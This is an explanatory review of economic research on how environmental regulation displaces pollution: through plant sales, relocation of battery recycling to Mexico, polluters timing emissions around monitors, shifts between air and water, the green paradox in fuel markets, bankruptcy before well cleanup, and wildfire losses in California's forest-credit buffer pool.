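Benincasa and colleagues also cite two recent European studies. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean found that French firms imported more dirty products from outside the European trading scheme as it became stricter. This may be consistent with the findings of Dussaux and colleagues, whose data end in 2014, when permits were still cheap. Martin, Muûls and Stoerk found no significant effect on the performance of Belgian firms whose suppliers faced the carbon price, though those firms spread their purchases over more suppliers.

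### Selling polluting plants

When a company sells a plant, the plant's pollution can disappear from the company's accounts but continue in the same place. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, examined 888 sales of polluting industrial plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They built an index of environmental pressure on a company from several signs, including coverage by rating agencies, ownership by pension funds and past environmental incidents.

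An increase of one standard deviation in the index of pressure on companies raised the likelihood that they would sell a plant by 54%, compared with 9–31% for closing a plant or doing more to control its pollution. If companies normally sold 10 out of every 1,000 plants in a year, they would sell about 15 under the greater pressure.

The buyers faced less scrutiny than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, which many investors use to judge companies. In an earlier manuscript, Duchin and colleagues found that the buyers had a lower average risk of default than the sellers, so they were not especially fragile firms, unlike some companies that buy old oil wells and later abandon them.

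Toxic emissions and efforts to control pollution changed no differently at the sold plants than at plants that stayed with their owners. This comparison could be misleading if companies kept the plants they could clean up and sold the rest, or if buyers cut production at their other plants. The researchers therefore added up emissions from all the buyers' and sellers' plants and found no decline in the total.

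A sale that leaves emissions unchanged is equivalent to a leakage rate of 100%, although the plant's neighbours breathe the same air as before.

A sale could reduce pollution if the buyer ran the plant better. *Environmental Performance and the Market for Corporate Assets* (Berchicci, Dowell and King, 2017) explored the idea that sales can be beneficial by transferring specialised skills. Duchin and colleagues' result is an average, so some plants may have become cleaner while others became dirtier.

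### What sellers and buyers gained

The sellers' environmental ratings rose by an average of 160% after a sale, though that figure probably makes the improvement sound larger than it was. In the earlier manuscript, Duchin and colleagues put the gain at 27% of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the usual differences between companies.

The chance that the EPA would take enforcement action against a seller fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7%. Some of this fall is expected, because a company with fewer polluting plants has fewer opportunities to break the rules. Sellers' shares also performed better when the companies sold their dirtiest plants.

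Buyers gained by paying less for dirtier plants. For the most polluting plants, the buyers' market value rose by roughly $400 million more than the sellers'. This suggests that companies under pressure were willing to accept less to get rid of these plants.

Many sellers stayed connected to the plant through supply contracts or joint ventures with the buyer, some formed before the sale and others after it. In an interview with Moist (2025) for *The Pollution Shell Game*, Xu called the sales a "cosmetic" redrawing of the company's boundary but stressed that they are legal. Sellers also talked more about their environmental progress in calls with investors after these sales. Ratings, enforcement and business ties did not change in the same way after sales of non-polluting plants, so these changes are not general effects of selling a plant.

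Duchin and colleagues say the plant sales may be greenwashing, which means giving a false impression of environmental progress. The evidence fits that interpretation but does not establish what managers intended. A plant may simply be worth more to an owner whom investors and campaigners watch less closely.

### What supplier reporting catches and misses

Duchin and colleagues recommend that ratings include pollution from a company's suppliers and business partners. A sold plant's pollution would then count in the seller's rating if the seller still bought the plant's output, but not if the plant sold everything to other customers. Ratings would also have to include the toxic chemicals in this study, because the usual scope 3 figures count only greenhouse gases.

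Supplier reporting can detect outsourcing. After California's cap began, companies with at least one regulated supplier had higher scope 3 emissions relative to their size than similar companies without one. Benincasa and colleagues consider this consistent with leakage.

Detecting a switch to a higher-emitting supplier depends on having data from the actual suppliers. Suppose a company replaces a parts supplier that emits 10 tonnes with one that emits 14. If it uses data from both suppliers, its reported scope 3 emissions rise by 4 tonnes. If it applies an industry average of 12 tonnes to both, the reported figure stays at 12. Even accurate figures would not show why the company switched, just as national accounts of embodied emissions cannot show why imports grew.

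Corporate customers based in Democratic-led states, and those that had paid more attention to climate risks before the cap, were less likely to drop regulated suppliers. Benincasa and colleagues suggest that these customers wanted to keep suppliers they expected to become cleaner.

### Used batteries sent to Mexico

*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) traces how harm from recycling lead-acid batteries moved from the United States to Mexico. Greenhouse gas accounts would not have captured this harm. Battery recycling supplied about 90% of the refined lead produced in the United States in 2009. Recycling plants can release lead into the air, and exposure is especially dangerous for young children and fetuses.

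In January 2009, the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Mexico was also the only developing country to which American firms could readily send used batteries, because the United States has not ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and had separate export agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

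Tanaka and colleagues first checked whether the new limit made American air cleaner. They used 142 monitors within two miles of lead-emitting plants to compare places that had been above the new limit with places already below it. Lead levels in the places above the limit had averaged 0.549 micrograms, and fell by 0.242 micrograms, or 44%, relative to the others. Most of the plants in those places were battery recyclers.

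Cleaner equipment may explain much of this improvement. American production of lead from recycled batteries fell by only 13% between 2007 and 2014, though that figure includes a large new plant. Five of the 15 recycling plants operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014.

Meanwhile, battery exports to Mexico, which had been roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test for sudden changes in a trend placed the break between May and August 2009, a few months after the new limit took effect. Battery exports also grew faster than exports of other products from the same broad metals sector, so a general rise in metals trade could not explain the increase.

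The researchers then used Mexico's economic censuses to see whether recyclers there had expanded. They compared the recyclers' growth in value added (sales minus the cost of bought inputs) with that of other metal industries.

| Growth in value added | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican battery recyclers | 62% | 243% |
| Other Mexican metal industries, average | 78% | −2% |

Recyclers grew more slowly than the average metal industry before the American limit changed, and far faster afterwards. The census takes place only every five years, so it cannot show exactly when the faster growth began. The figures also cover only eight plants in 2003, 11 in 2008 and 15 in 2013.

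### Births near the recycling plants

Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They compared births in the same hospital in the same year, so changes in a hospital's quality or mix of patients should not distort the result.

Before 2009, 9.5% of babies across all hospitals weighed less than 2.5 kilograms. That share rose by 2.0 percentage points near the plants relative to areas farther away, or about 20 more babies in every 1,000. In Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer mothers, the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%. There was no statistically significant effect in private or other public hospitals.

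The evidence is strongest for the Ministry of Health hospitals, whose records go back to 2005. In those records, low birthweight was not becoming more common near the plants before 2009, and it increased that year. The estimate for all hospitals relies on birth certificates that cover only one year before the increase, 2008.

The effects are large compared with those in most earlier research. When new industrial plants opened in the United States, the share of underweight babies within a mile rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the effects were larger in their study because battery recyclers emit unusually large amounts of lead and the mothers in Ministry of Health hospitals were especially vulnerable. They found no consistent effect on premature births or on the chance that a pregnancy ended in a live birth.

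Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City during these years, so the researchers could not confirm that it rose around the recycling plants. They inferred greater exposure from the growth in recycling and the change in birthweights. Something else could in principle explain that change, but it would have to affect only the areas closest to the plants, start in 2009 and coincide with the rise in battery exports.

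Tanaka and colleagues did not estimate how much the new limit improved health in the United States. People living near the affected American plants also tended to be poor, so they may have benefited considerably. The study shows that the regulation harmed people outside the United States, but not whether that harm exceeded the benefit inside the country.

### How far one industry generalises

Tanaka and colleagues present their findings as a counterexample to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2020*, which stated that strict environmental regulation "has not led to large relocations to countries with less-strict standards". Both can be true if most industries did not move. Battery recycling is a small industry, so its departure would barely affect a country's total trade or investment. An earlier study by Rema Hanna found that stricter American air pollution rules led companies to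 invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries.

Battery recycling may also be unusually easy to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier argued in 2005 that industries with high pollution control costs tend to be the least mobile, which helps explain why many studies find little relocation. Recyclers have high control costs, but used batteries and the recovered lead are relatively easy to transport. The Mexican findings therefore apply better to industries with similarly portable materials than to those producing heavy goods such as cement.

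## Pollution on unmonitored days, at borders and in other media

Nobody measured lead in the air around Mexico's battery recycling plants, so Tanaka and colleagues had to infer that it rose. Within a single country, researchers can sometimes observe both monitored and unmonitored pollution, because they know which days, places or pollutants the official instruments cover and have other data, such as satellite readings, for the rest.

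These comparisons also isolate the effect of measurement better than comparisons between countries, which differ in wages and much else besides their environmental rules. A US county must meet the same air standard on Tuesday and Wednesday, even if its monitor runs only on Tuesday. If the air is cleaner on the days the monitor runs, differences in law or wages cannot be the reason.

### Days when the monitors are off

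The EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits for particles in the air. A county that fails is labeled "nonattainment". Its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and it can lose federal highway funding. Daily monitoring costs about twice as much as monitoring every sixth day, so the EPA allows many sites to follow the six-day schedule. It publishes the monitoring calendar a year ahead.

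In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used NASA satellite measurements of how particles scatter and absorb sunlight to estimate particle levels around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Levels were about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, a gap similar to the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

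Few other causes could produce a six-day cycle. The monitored day falls equally often on each day of the week, so weekly traffic patterns cannot explain the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that monitor every day, or around more than 800 hazardous-pollutant monitors, most of which follow the same calendar but are not used to enforce any standard. At 490 other sites, the gap was about 2.1% until monitoring stopped, and then it closed.

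After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it would have run and barely changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days without shifting that pollution to unmonitored ones. The air on unmonitored days was no worse than it would have been without the monitor, so this is not leakage. But the official figure was too low because it covered only monitored days. If the air contains 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre on five unmonitored days and 9.84 on the monitored sixth, the official average is 9.84 and the true one is 9.97.

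The gap exceeded 7% after months in which a county's fine particles had averaged more than the annual limit of 15 micrograms, and was close to zero after months of clean air. With a 7% gap, a county averaging 15.5 micrograms would record 14.4, which is under the limit. But the limit applied to a three-year average, so a few such months could change the status only of counties that were already near it.

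Zou doubts that factories coordinated these cuts, since they rarely have access to the previous month's readings. Local governments do have access, and they can warn residents of bad air and ask them to drive less. Across 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013, governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to about 100 extra warnings, which can explain only part of the gap.

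Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and can easily reschedule work. Spare capacity also helped the Californian companies that shifted production between plants. But the satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and cannot show which factory or road the missing pollution would have come from.

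Officials can also switch a monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors shut down when local governments forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Upstream and downstream of river monitors

A river monitor detects only pollution that enters the water upstream. In 2003, China's central government began setting targets for its monitoring stations and linking local officials' promotion to the readings. This gave officials a strong reason to restrain factories just upstream of a station but little reason to restrain those just downstream.

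He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared firms around 161 stations between 2000 and 2007. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a boundary where other conditions should change only gradually. Their main measure of pollution, and the government's main target, was chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in wastewater.

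Firms just upstream emitted 52–57% less COD than firms just downstream. The upstream firms operated for about 200 fewer hours a year, used less fresh water and had more treatment equipment. In polluting industries, they were at least 24% less productive, mainly because they had spent money on equipment that reduced pollution without increasing output.

The government chose the station sites mainly for their hydrology, before the readings had political importance, and built many of them at older stations that measured river flow. This makes it less likely that it placed them where upstream firms were already different. The productivity gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and opened in 2003. It did not appear in non-polluting industries or among firms more than about five kilometres upstream, whose pollution largely disperses before it reaches the station. Emissions of two air pollutants,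 which the stations do not measure, were similar on both sides of the stations.

Other results suggest that local officials were responsible for the productivity gap. It was large where the city's Communist Party secretary was young enough to be promoted, and small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was close to the age limit. It was also larger around automatic stations, whose readings are harder to falsify. Upstream firms paid more in pollution fees than downstream firms, despite emitting less.

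He and colleagues also checked whether downstream firms had gained business from their upstream neighbours. They replaced the downstream firms in their comparison with similar ones far from any station and found no significant spillover. As with the American particle monitors, the measured part of the environment improved more than the rest, but the rest showed no clear sign of getting worse.

This test could have missed some displacement. The researchers excluded firms that belonged to larger companies, about 5% of the total, because those larger companies might have shifted production between plants. They also found that polluting firms increasingly avoided upstream locations in later years. Large factories are expensive to move, so a study of the first few years may capture the extra treatment equipment but not the relocation that follows.

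The emissions data are less independent than Zou's satellite readings because firms reported their own figures. Government auditors checked a random selection, and officials could not use the data to punish firms, which reduced the incentive to lie. The productivity figures come from a separate survey and support the same conclusion.

Official readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007. If firms near the stations cleaned up more than others, those readings overstate the improvement in the rivers as a whole. But total industrial COD emissions also fell, by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007, so the improvement was not confined to places just upstream of the monitors.

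### Coal plants near downwind borders

Wind creates a similar incentive for American power plants. A plant near the downwind edge of its county sends most of its pollution to monitors and residents outside the county. But power plants also need water, and rivers often form borders, so a plant's location near a border does not by itself show an intent to export pollution.

A need for water might draw a plant to a border, but it should not make the downwind border more attractive than the upwind one. Morehouse and Rubin (2021), in *Downwind and Out*, therefore used long-term wind records to compare the area of each plant's county that lies downwind of the plant with the area upwind. If companies did not choose sites to send pollution across the border, about half of all plants should have less area downwind than upwind.

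| Share of plants with less area downwind than upwind | Within the county | Within the state |
|---|---|---|
| 515 coal plants | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| 1,258 natural gas plants | 48.7% | 45.7% |

Both coal figures are statistically significant. Gas plants, which have many of the same practical needs but pollute much less, show no such tendency. By the county figure, 297 coal plants had less area downwind, about 40 more than expected by chance. The total would be the same if companies or officials had deliberately chosen such sites for 79 plants and the other 436 had split evenly, so deliberate siting could account for the location of roughly one coal plant in seven.

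The evidence that these plants were avoiding monitors is weaker. The county pattern was about as strong among plants that opened before the Clean Air Act of 1963 as among later ones. The EPA began setting national air standards only in the early 1970s, so the older plants cannot have been avoiding monitors that enforced those standards. Local officials may have wanted to protect their own residents, which would still move harm elsewhere but would not be a response to measurement.

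Companies' choices about which coal plants to keep could also have produced some of the pattern in the data, which cover plants listed between 2010 and 2018. Morehouse and Rubin suggest that companies may have preferred to replace coal units with gas where the downwind area was large. If so, the remaining coal plants would tend to have small downwind areas even if their builders had ignored the wind.

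Federal attention to interstate pollution under the Act may also have discouraged companies from building coal plants in counties on a state border. The share of new coal plants in these counties fell from about 65% before 1963 to 50% afterwards, while the share of new gas plants barely changed. Most of the coal plants that companies did build there still had less of the county downwind than upwind.

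Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, studied other industries and report that major air polluters are more likely than solid-waste polluters to be near a state's downwind border. Wind does not carry solid waste away, so its producers have less reason to consider wind when choosing a site. This comparison again concerns where plants are, not how they respond to monitoring.

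In *Go with the Wind*, Sun (2025) studied how emissions from existing coal plants changed with the wind between 2011 and 2022. When the wind was one standard deviation more favourable for carrying pollution away from the nearest monitor, sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 0.8%, or about 78 kilograms a day, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose by 0.4%. Because a plant cannot move from day to day, where it was built cannot explain these changes.

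Weather can affect electricity demand, but the plants did not burn significantly more fuel on these days. They emitted more sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides per unit of fuel, which suggests that operators turned down their pollution controls. Carbon dioxide per unit of fuel, which those controls do not reduce, did not change significantly. Gas plants showed no such response. Among coal plants, the effect was stronger when the nearest monitor was in the same state and not statistically significant when it was in another state.

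Instruments inside the smokestacks recorded the extra emissions every hour and sent the data to the government. Regulators could therefore see the pollution, but it was less likely to affect the outdoor readings that determine a county's status. Operators appear to have responded to the outdoor readings, which carried the larger penalty.

### Taller smokestacks

A standard based on local air quality can encourage companies to spread pollution instead of reducing it. When national air standards took effect in the early 1970s, inspectors judged compliance by the concentration of pollutants near the ground. A taller smokestack lowers the local concentration without removing any pollution, because it releases smoke into faster winds higher up.

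Power companies built many such stacks to help meet the standards. The United States had two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to *Air Quality* (2011), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The alternative, a full set of pollution controls, costs $107 million to $165 million for a typical coal plant, by an estimate that GAO cites.

Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, of which 30 tonnes stay in the surrounding area. A taller stack reduces the local amount to 10 tonnes, so the amount that travels further rises from 70 tonnes to 90. The entire 20-tonne local reduction has moved elsewhere, which is equivalent to a leakage rate of 100%. The harm may differ, because the pollution is more dilute but also has more time to form fine particles and ozone.

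In 1977, Congress removed much of the incentive to build tall stacks. States could no longer give a plant credit for any stack height beyond what it needed to stop nearby buildings from pulling the smoke down to the ground. The usual formula is the height of the nearest large structure plus one and a half times its height or width, whichever is smaller. For a building 240 feet high and at least as wide, credit stops at 600 feet. A company could still build an 800-foot stack, but the extra 200 feet would not help it meet its emissions limit.

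After that, the number of tall stacks is a poor guide to avoidance. Companies opened 47 between 2007 and 2010, but most of these replaced older stacks when plants installed pollution controls, which can make the exhaust cooler and wetter.

The stacks' contribution to pollution in other states is also uncertain. Taller stacks generally spread pollution further, but the experts GAO consulted could not separate the effect of height from the effects of weather, total emissions, and exhaust temperature and speed. In the journal version of their study, Morehouse and Rubin estimate that half of coal plants' emissions leave the state within six hours and 99% leave the county. That estimate covers stacks of all heights, so it does not show how much less pollution would have travelled from shorter ones.

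### From air to water

Pollution can also fall outside an air standard without leaving the factory site. GAO describes scrubbers that spray a liquid containing limestone into exhaust gas. They remove sulphur dioxide from the gas but leave a wet solid that the plant must sell or dispose of. If the rules for air are stricter than those for water or land, a company may have an incentive to reduce air pollution by shifting it to water or land.

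Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register that Li and Zhou used to study outsourcing. Plants report their releases to both air and water. The Clean Air Act regulates plants more strictly in some counties than in others, so Gibson could compare regulated plants with unregulated ones.

Regulation increased plants' releases to water by 105% and their ratio of water to air releases by 177%. If both figures describe the same plants, their air releases fell by about 26% (2.05 / 2.77 = 0.74).

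These percentages alone do not show how much of the cut in air pollution was offset, because that depends on how much a plant originally released to air and to water. Suppose a plant originally released 100 tonnes to air and 5 tonnes to water. Its air releases would fall by 26 tonnes and its water releases would rise by about 5, offsetting a fifth of the cut. If it had originally released 25 tonnes to water, the rise would be about 26 tonnes, offsetting the whole cut. A tonne in a river may also do more or less harm than a tonne in the air.

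Gibson also found that regulating an average plant increased air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants by 11%. In the 2016 working paper, Gibson had estimated the increase at 13% and calculated that it offset 57% of the regulated companies' cuts. This is further evidence that production or pollution moves between sister plants, as happened in China and California.

An earlier study reached a different conclusion about water. Greenstone (2003) examined iron and steel plants' releases to air, water and land from 1987 to 1997, again comparing counties that met the air standards with counties that did not. Stricter air regulation was associated with lower emissions. Gibson (2014) acknowledges in *Dirty and perverse* that neither Greenstone nor a 2009 study by Gamper-Rabindran found that pollution shifted to other media.

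Both conclusions could be right if iron and steel plants had fewer opportunities to shift pollution than plants in other industries. A study of one industry could also miss a modest effect, though a doubling of water releases would be harder to miss. Gibson relies on releases that the plants estimate and report themselves, and nobody independently measured the water. The shift from air to water is therefore less certain than the gap between monitored and unmonitored days.

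A target can also leave out other pollutants in the same river. Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied Chinese rules that focused on chemical oxygen demand (COD) and were stricter in some places than others. Polluting activity moved upstream, where it caused more damage downstream. They also argue that officials had little incentive to cut more harmful pollutants that the rules did not target, such as lead and mercury, though this argument is not evidence that those pollutants increased.

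In He and colleagues' study, efforts to reduce COD may also have reduced ammonia nitrogen. Firms just upstream of the monitors appeared to release less of it per unit of output, although nearly half the firms did not report their ammonia nitrogen emissions. Treating wastewater can remove several pollutants at once, so a target for one pollutant does not necessarily increase the others.

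## Harm moved before or after the period measured

Zou studied American particle monitors that ran every sixth day, so unmeasured pollution was always within a few days of a measurement. Other targets start or end on a fixed date, and harm can occur years before the start or after the end. Fuel producers can sell more before a carbon price begins. An oil company can go bankrupt before it cleans up its wells, and a forest can burn after a polluter has used carbon credits from it to justify emissions.

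### Selling fuel before a carbon price begins

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn coined the term "green paradox" for climate policies that speed up global warming. In *Public Policies against Global Warming* (Sinn, 2008), he argued that countries with climate targets had tried to reduce demand for fuel without considering how fuel owners would respond. An owner can sell oil now and invest the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. If a future carbon price will reduce what the owner can earn by waiting, selling now becomes more attractive. The extra supply lowers today's oil price, so consumers burn more.

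Suppose competing producers own 60 units of oil, each of which would release one tonne of carbon dioxide. They can sell the oil over two periods, and the price per unit in each period is $90 minus $1 for every unit sold in that period. Extraction is free, and there is no interest. Without a climate policy, producers sell 30 units in each period at $60 per unit.

Now the government announces a tax of $30 per tonne, starting in the second period. Producers bring sales forward until they earn the same per tonne in both periods. They sell 45 tonnes' worth at $45 in the first period and 15 at $75 in the second, when they keep $45 after tax.

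This assumes that producers will eventually sell all the oil. In another version, oil is plentiful but each additional tonne costs $1 more to extract than the last. The tax then makes the most expensive oil unprofitable to extract.

| Tonnes emitted | Before the tax starts | After it starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, either version | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Future tax, fixed stock of oil | 45 | 15 | 60 |
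| Future tax, rising extraction costs | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The leakage rate is 100% with a fixed stock and 50% with rising costs. In both versions, emissions fall by 30 tonnes from the first period to the second, so a government that compared the two periods would credit the tax with a 30-tonne cut. The tax actually reduces total emissions over both periods by 10 tonnes with rising costs and not at all with a fixed stock.

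When the stock is fixed, the timing of the tax matters more than its level. If the $30 tax applied in both periods, producers would sell 30 tonnes' worth in each, as they did without it. If the tax started high and then fell, they would delay some sales. When interest is taken into account, they bring sales forward only if they expect the loss from climate policy to grow faster than the interest rate. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, doubts that governments could commit to a tax schedule that avoids earlier sales, because their successors might tighten it. He favours a worldwide cap on emissions instead.

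Sinn also argues that fear of climate policy helps explain why oil, adjusted for inflation, cost about the same in April 2015 as it did just before the price jump of 1979. Too many other things affected oil prices over those decades for this comparison to be a good test of his argument.

### How fuel markets responded

The US Acid Rain Program allowed a better test. This sulphur dioxide trading scheme became law in November 1990 but did not apply to the oldest and dirtiest coal plants until January 1995. In the meantime, mine owners had a reason to sell more coal, especially high-sulphur coal. *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) examined whether coal became cheaper and whether power plants bought more of it or switched to dirtier kinds.

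In their 2012 working paper, Di Maria and colleagues found that coal prices on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract, were about 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. But the plants that would come under the cap in 1995 did not buy significantly more coal than other plants in the same states, and the coal they bought on the spot market became slightly cleaner.

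Long-term contracts probably limited the response. They lasted about ten years on average, and spot purchases made up only 10–20% of transactions. Among plants due to come under the cap, those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 14–17% relative to the rest.

The evidence on prices is weaker than it looks because the researchers had no unaffected coal market for comparison. The result for purchases has a better comparison group, but its margin of error is wide enough that purchases could have risen by about a tenth. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that market conditions and other regulations "largely prevented" a green paradox.

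Two later studies used the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but a similar effort in the Senate collapsed in April 2010 when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew. If the prospect of a cap had been holding down coal prices, the Senate effort's failure should have raised them. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that prices did rise for coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery. By April 2010, the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

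Lemoine argues in a 2013 draft that the bill would have reduced total emissions if it had passed, because the later cuts would have outweighed the early increase. Since it failed, nothing offset the increase. This evidence depends on one event, which took place during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

To avoid relying on one event, Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared daily changes in oil futures prices from May 2009 to December 2010 with an online betting market on whether the United States would adopt a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. The implied probability peaked at 57%, when the House passed a cap-and-trade bill. The results suggest that a rise in this probability from 0% to 100% would have lowered oil futures prices by about 3.4%.

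Several checks support their explanation. A weaker economy could also lower oil prices, but it should affect copper and aluminium prices too, and those showed no significant response. American oil stocks tended to fall when the bill became more likely, whereas a drop in demand would normally leave more oil in storage. If the betting market and oil prices were both following a longer trend, changes in the betting market might also have predicted the previous day's oil prices, but they did not.

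Norman and Schlenker inferred the rise in oil consumption from prices rather than observing it directly. They multiplied the 3.4% price fall by an earlier estimate that consumption rises 0.6% for every 1% fall in price, and concluded that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by about 2% before the cap began. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 2–4%. They estimate that the debate itself added 8–10 million tonnes of oil consumption over 20 months, or about one day's worldwide use.

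They also found no consistent response in coal futures, where Lemoine had found one. They suggest that air pollution rules already restricted American coal, so a carbon cap would have changed less. Both studies found that fuel markets anticipate climate policy, but they found the response in different fuels.

### Investors who leave early

A future carbon price also gives companies a reason not to build coal power stations. Suppose a station costs $1 billion and earns $50 million a year, so it takes 20 years to pay for itself. If investors expect a carbon price to close it after ten years, they would recover only half their money and may decide not to build it. Emissions then fall before the policy begins, the opposite of a green paradox.

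Nico Bauer and colleagues simulated how coal investors and oil producers respond to an expected carbon price. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018), investors in the simulations begin leaving coal power about ten years before carbon pricing starts, which lowers emissions over that period by 5–20%. Some oil producers pump more, but this effect is smaller because a carbon price adds proportionally less to the cost of oil than to the cost of coal. Total emissions rise only if the carbon price starts very late, for example after 2050, and at a very low level.

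These results assume that governments can commit to a strong carbon price that is the same everywhere, and that investors believe them. Sinn's argument assumes the opposite. The Waxman-Markey bill, which failed, was not a credible commitment of this kind.

Oil production also requires long-lived investment in wells. In *The End of Oil*, Kellogg (2024) models a fall in oil demand to almost zero by the end of the century. With the best-supported inputs, lower investment reduces early production by more than the green paradox increases it. The green paradox substantially raises total extraction only if oil investments have short time horizons and producers value future income almost as highly as present income.

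Company data give some support to this view. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) estimates that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (Le Lann, 2026) found that the response depends on the policy. International companies from Europe and North America briefly cut investment in exploration and production when carbon pricing became stricter. Companies with oil and gas assets in their home country sped up such investment when the government there strengthened renewable energy subsidies, as the green paradox predicts.

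A company can drill fewer new wells while pumping its existing ones as before, so lower investment does not necessarily mean lower extraction. But the direct evidence for higher emissions is limited to a subset of American coal plants, and the other estimates come from price changes. This fits the conclusion of *An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) that the factors it reviews mostly weaken the case for concern.

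### Clean-up costs after bankruptcy

An oil or gas well earns money for years and then needs plugging so that it does not leak. A company that goes bankrupt before plugging its wells can leave that cost to the public. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

Suppose a driller with $1 million in assets has a 10% chance of causing a spill that would cost $5 million to clean up. Better equipment costing $200,000 would prevent the spill. The equipment is worth buying from society's point of view because it avoids an expected loss of $500,000. But bankruptcy limits the driller's own loss to $1 million, so the equipment saves the driller only $100,000 on average.

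Insurance can correct this. If the driller has to insure the remaining $4 million of damage, an insurer that prices by risk will charge about $400,000. The equipment is then worth its $200,000 price, because it saves the driller both that premium and its own expected loss of $100,000.

Texas introduced such a requirement in 2001. Insurers set premiums based on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to an American Economic Association summary of research on the reform. Using state records, Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

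Production moved between firms, as it did under China's Top 1,000 programme, but here this probably reduced the harm. The new rule made small firms pay for a risk they had left to others, and those that could not cover it cheaply lost business to firms that could. This is good evidence that charging a company in advance for later damage can change its behaviour, although it comes from one industry in one state.

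A bond covers cleanup costs only up to its value. Texas requires oil companies to post bonds that the state can use if they fail to plug their wells, and bases the amount on how many wells they have. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, the bonds did not prevent a wave of abandoned wells when 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year during the pandemic. A campaigner quoted in the article expected taxpayers to pay for plugging them.

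The gap between bonds and cleanup costs was also large among the biggest American oil and gas companies to go bankrupt between 2018 and 2020. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that these companies had bought $281 million in bonds, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they expected to owe for environmental damage. Cleaning up their 57,000 wells could cost as much as $10.3 billion, or about $180,000 per well, in which case the bonds would cover less than 3% of the cost.

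### Forest credits and fire

California's carbon market lets polluters cover some of their emissions with credits from forest projects. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that trees have kept out of the air. The consequences of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are effectively permanent, but a forest can burn or die of disease, so the benefit may end long after the polluter's accounts have closed.

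The programme promises that the carbon will stay stored for 100 years. To back this up, each project puts roughly 20% of its credits into a shared reserve called the buffer pool. When a fire releases credited carbon, the state cancels credits from the pool to make up for it.

Suppose five forests each earn 100 credits, sell 80 and deposit 20. The pool then holds 100 credits, enough to cover the complete loss of one forest. If a second forest also burns within the century, the pool has no credits left to cover the loss, and the emissions that buyers justified with that forest's credits remain in the atmosphere.

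In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, Badgley and colleagues (2022) found that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the buffer pool in less than a decade. Those losses equaled at least 95% of the credits meant to cover all fires for a century. A single disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects.

Keith (2021), in *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects*, had reached a more reassuring conclusion for the Climate Trust, an offset organisation. The pool held more than 30 million credits from 143 projects, and new deposits had more than kept up with losses. Both assessments can be correct, because Keith looked at the whole pool up to that point, while Badgley and colleagues asked whether it could last 100 years. New deposits also bring new forests to insure, so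 using them to cover losses from earlier fires leaves less protection for the newer projects.

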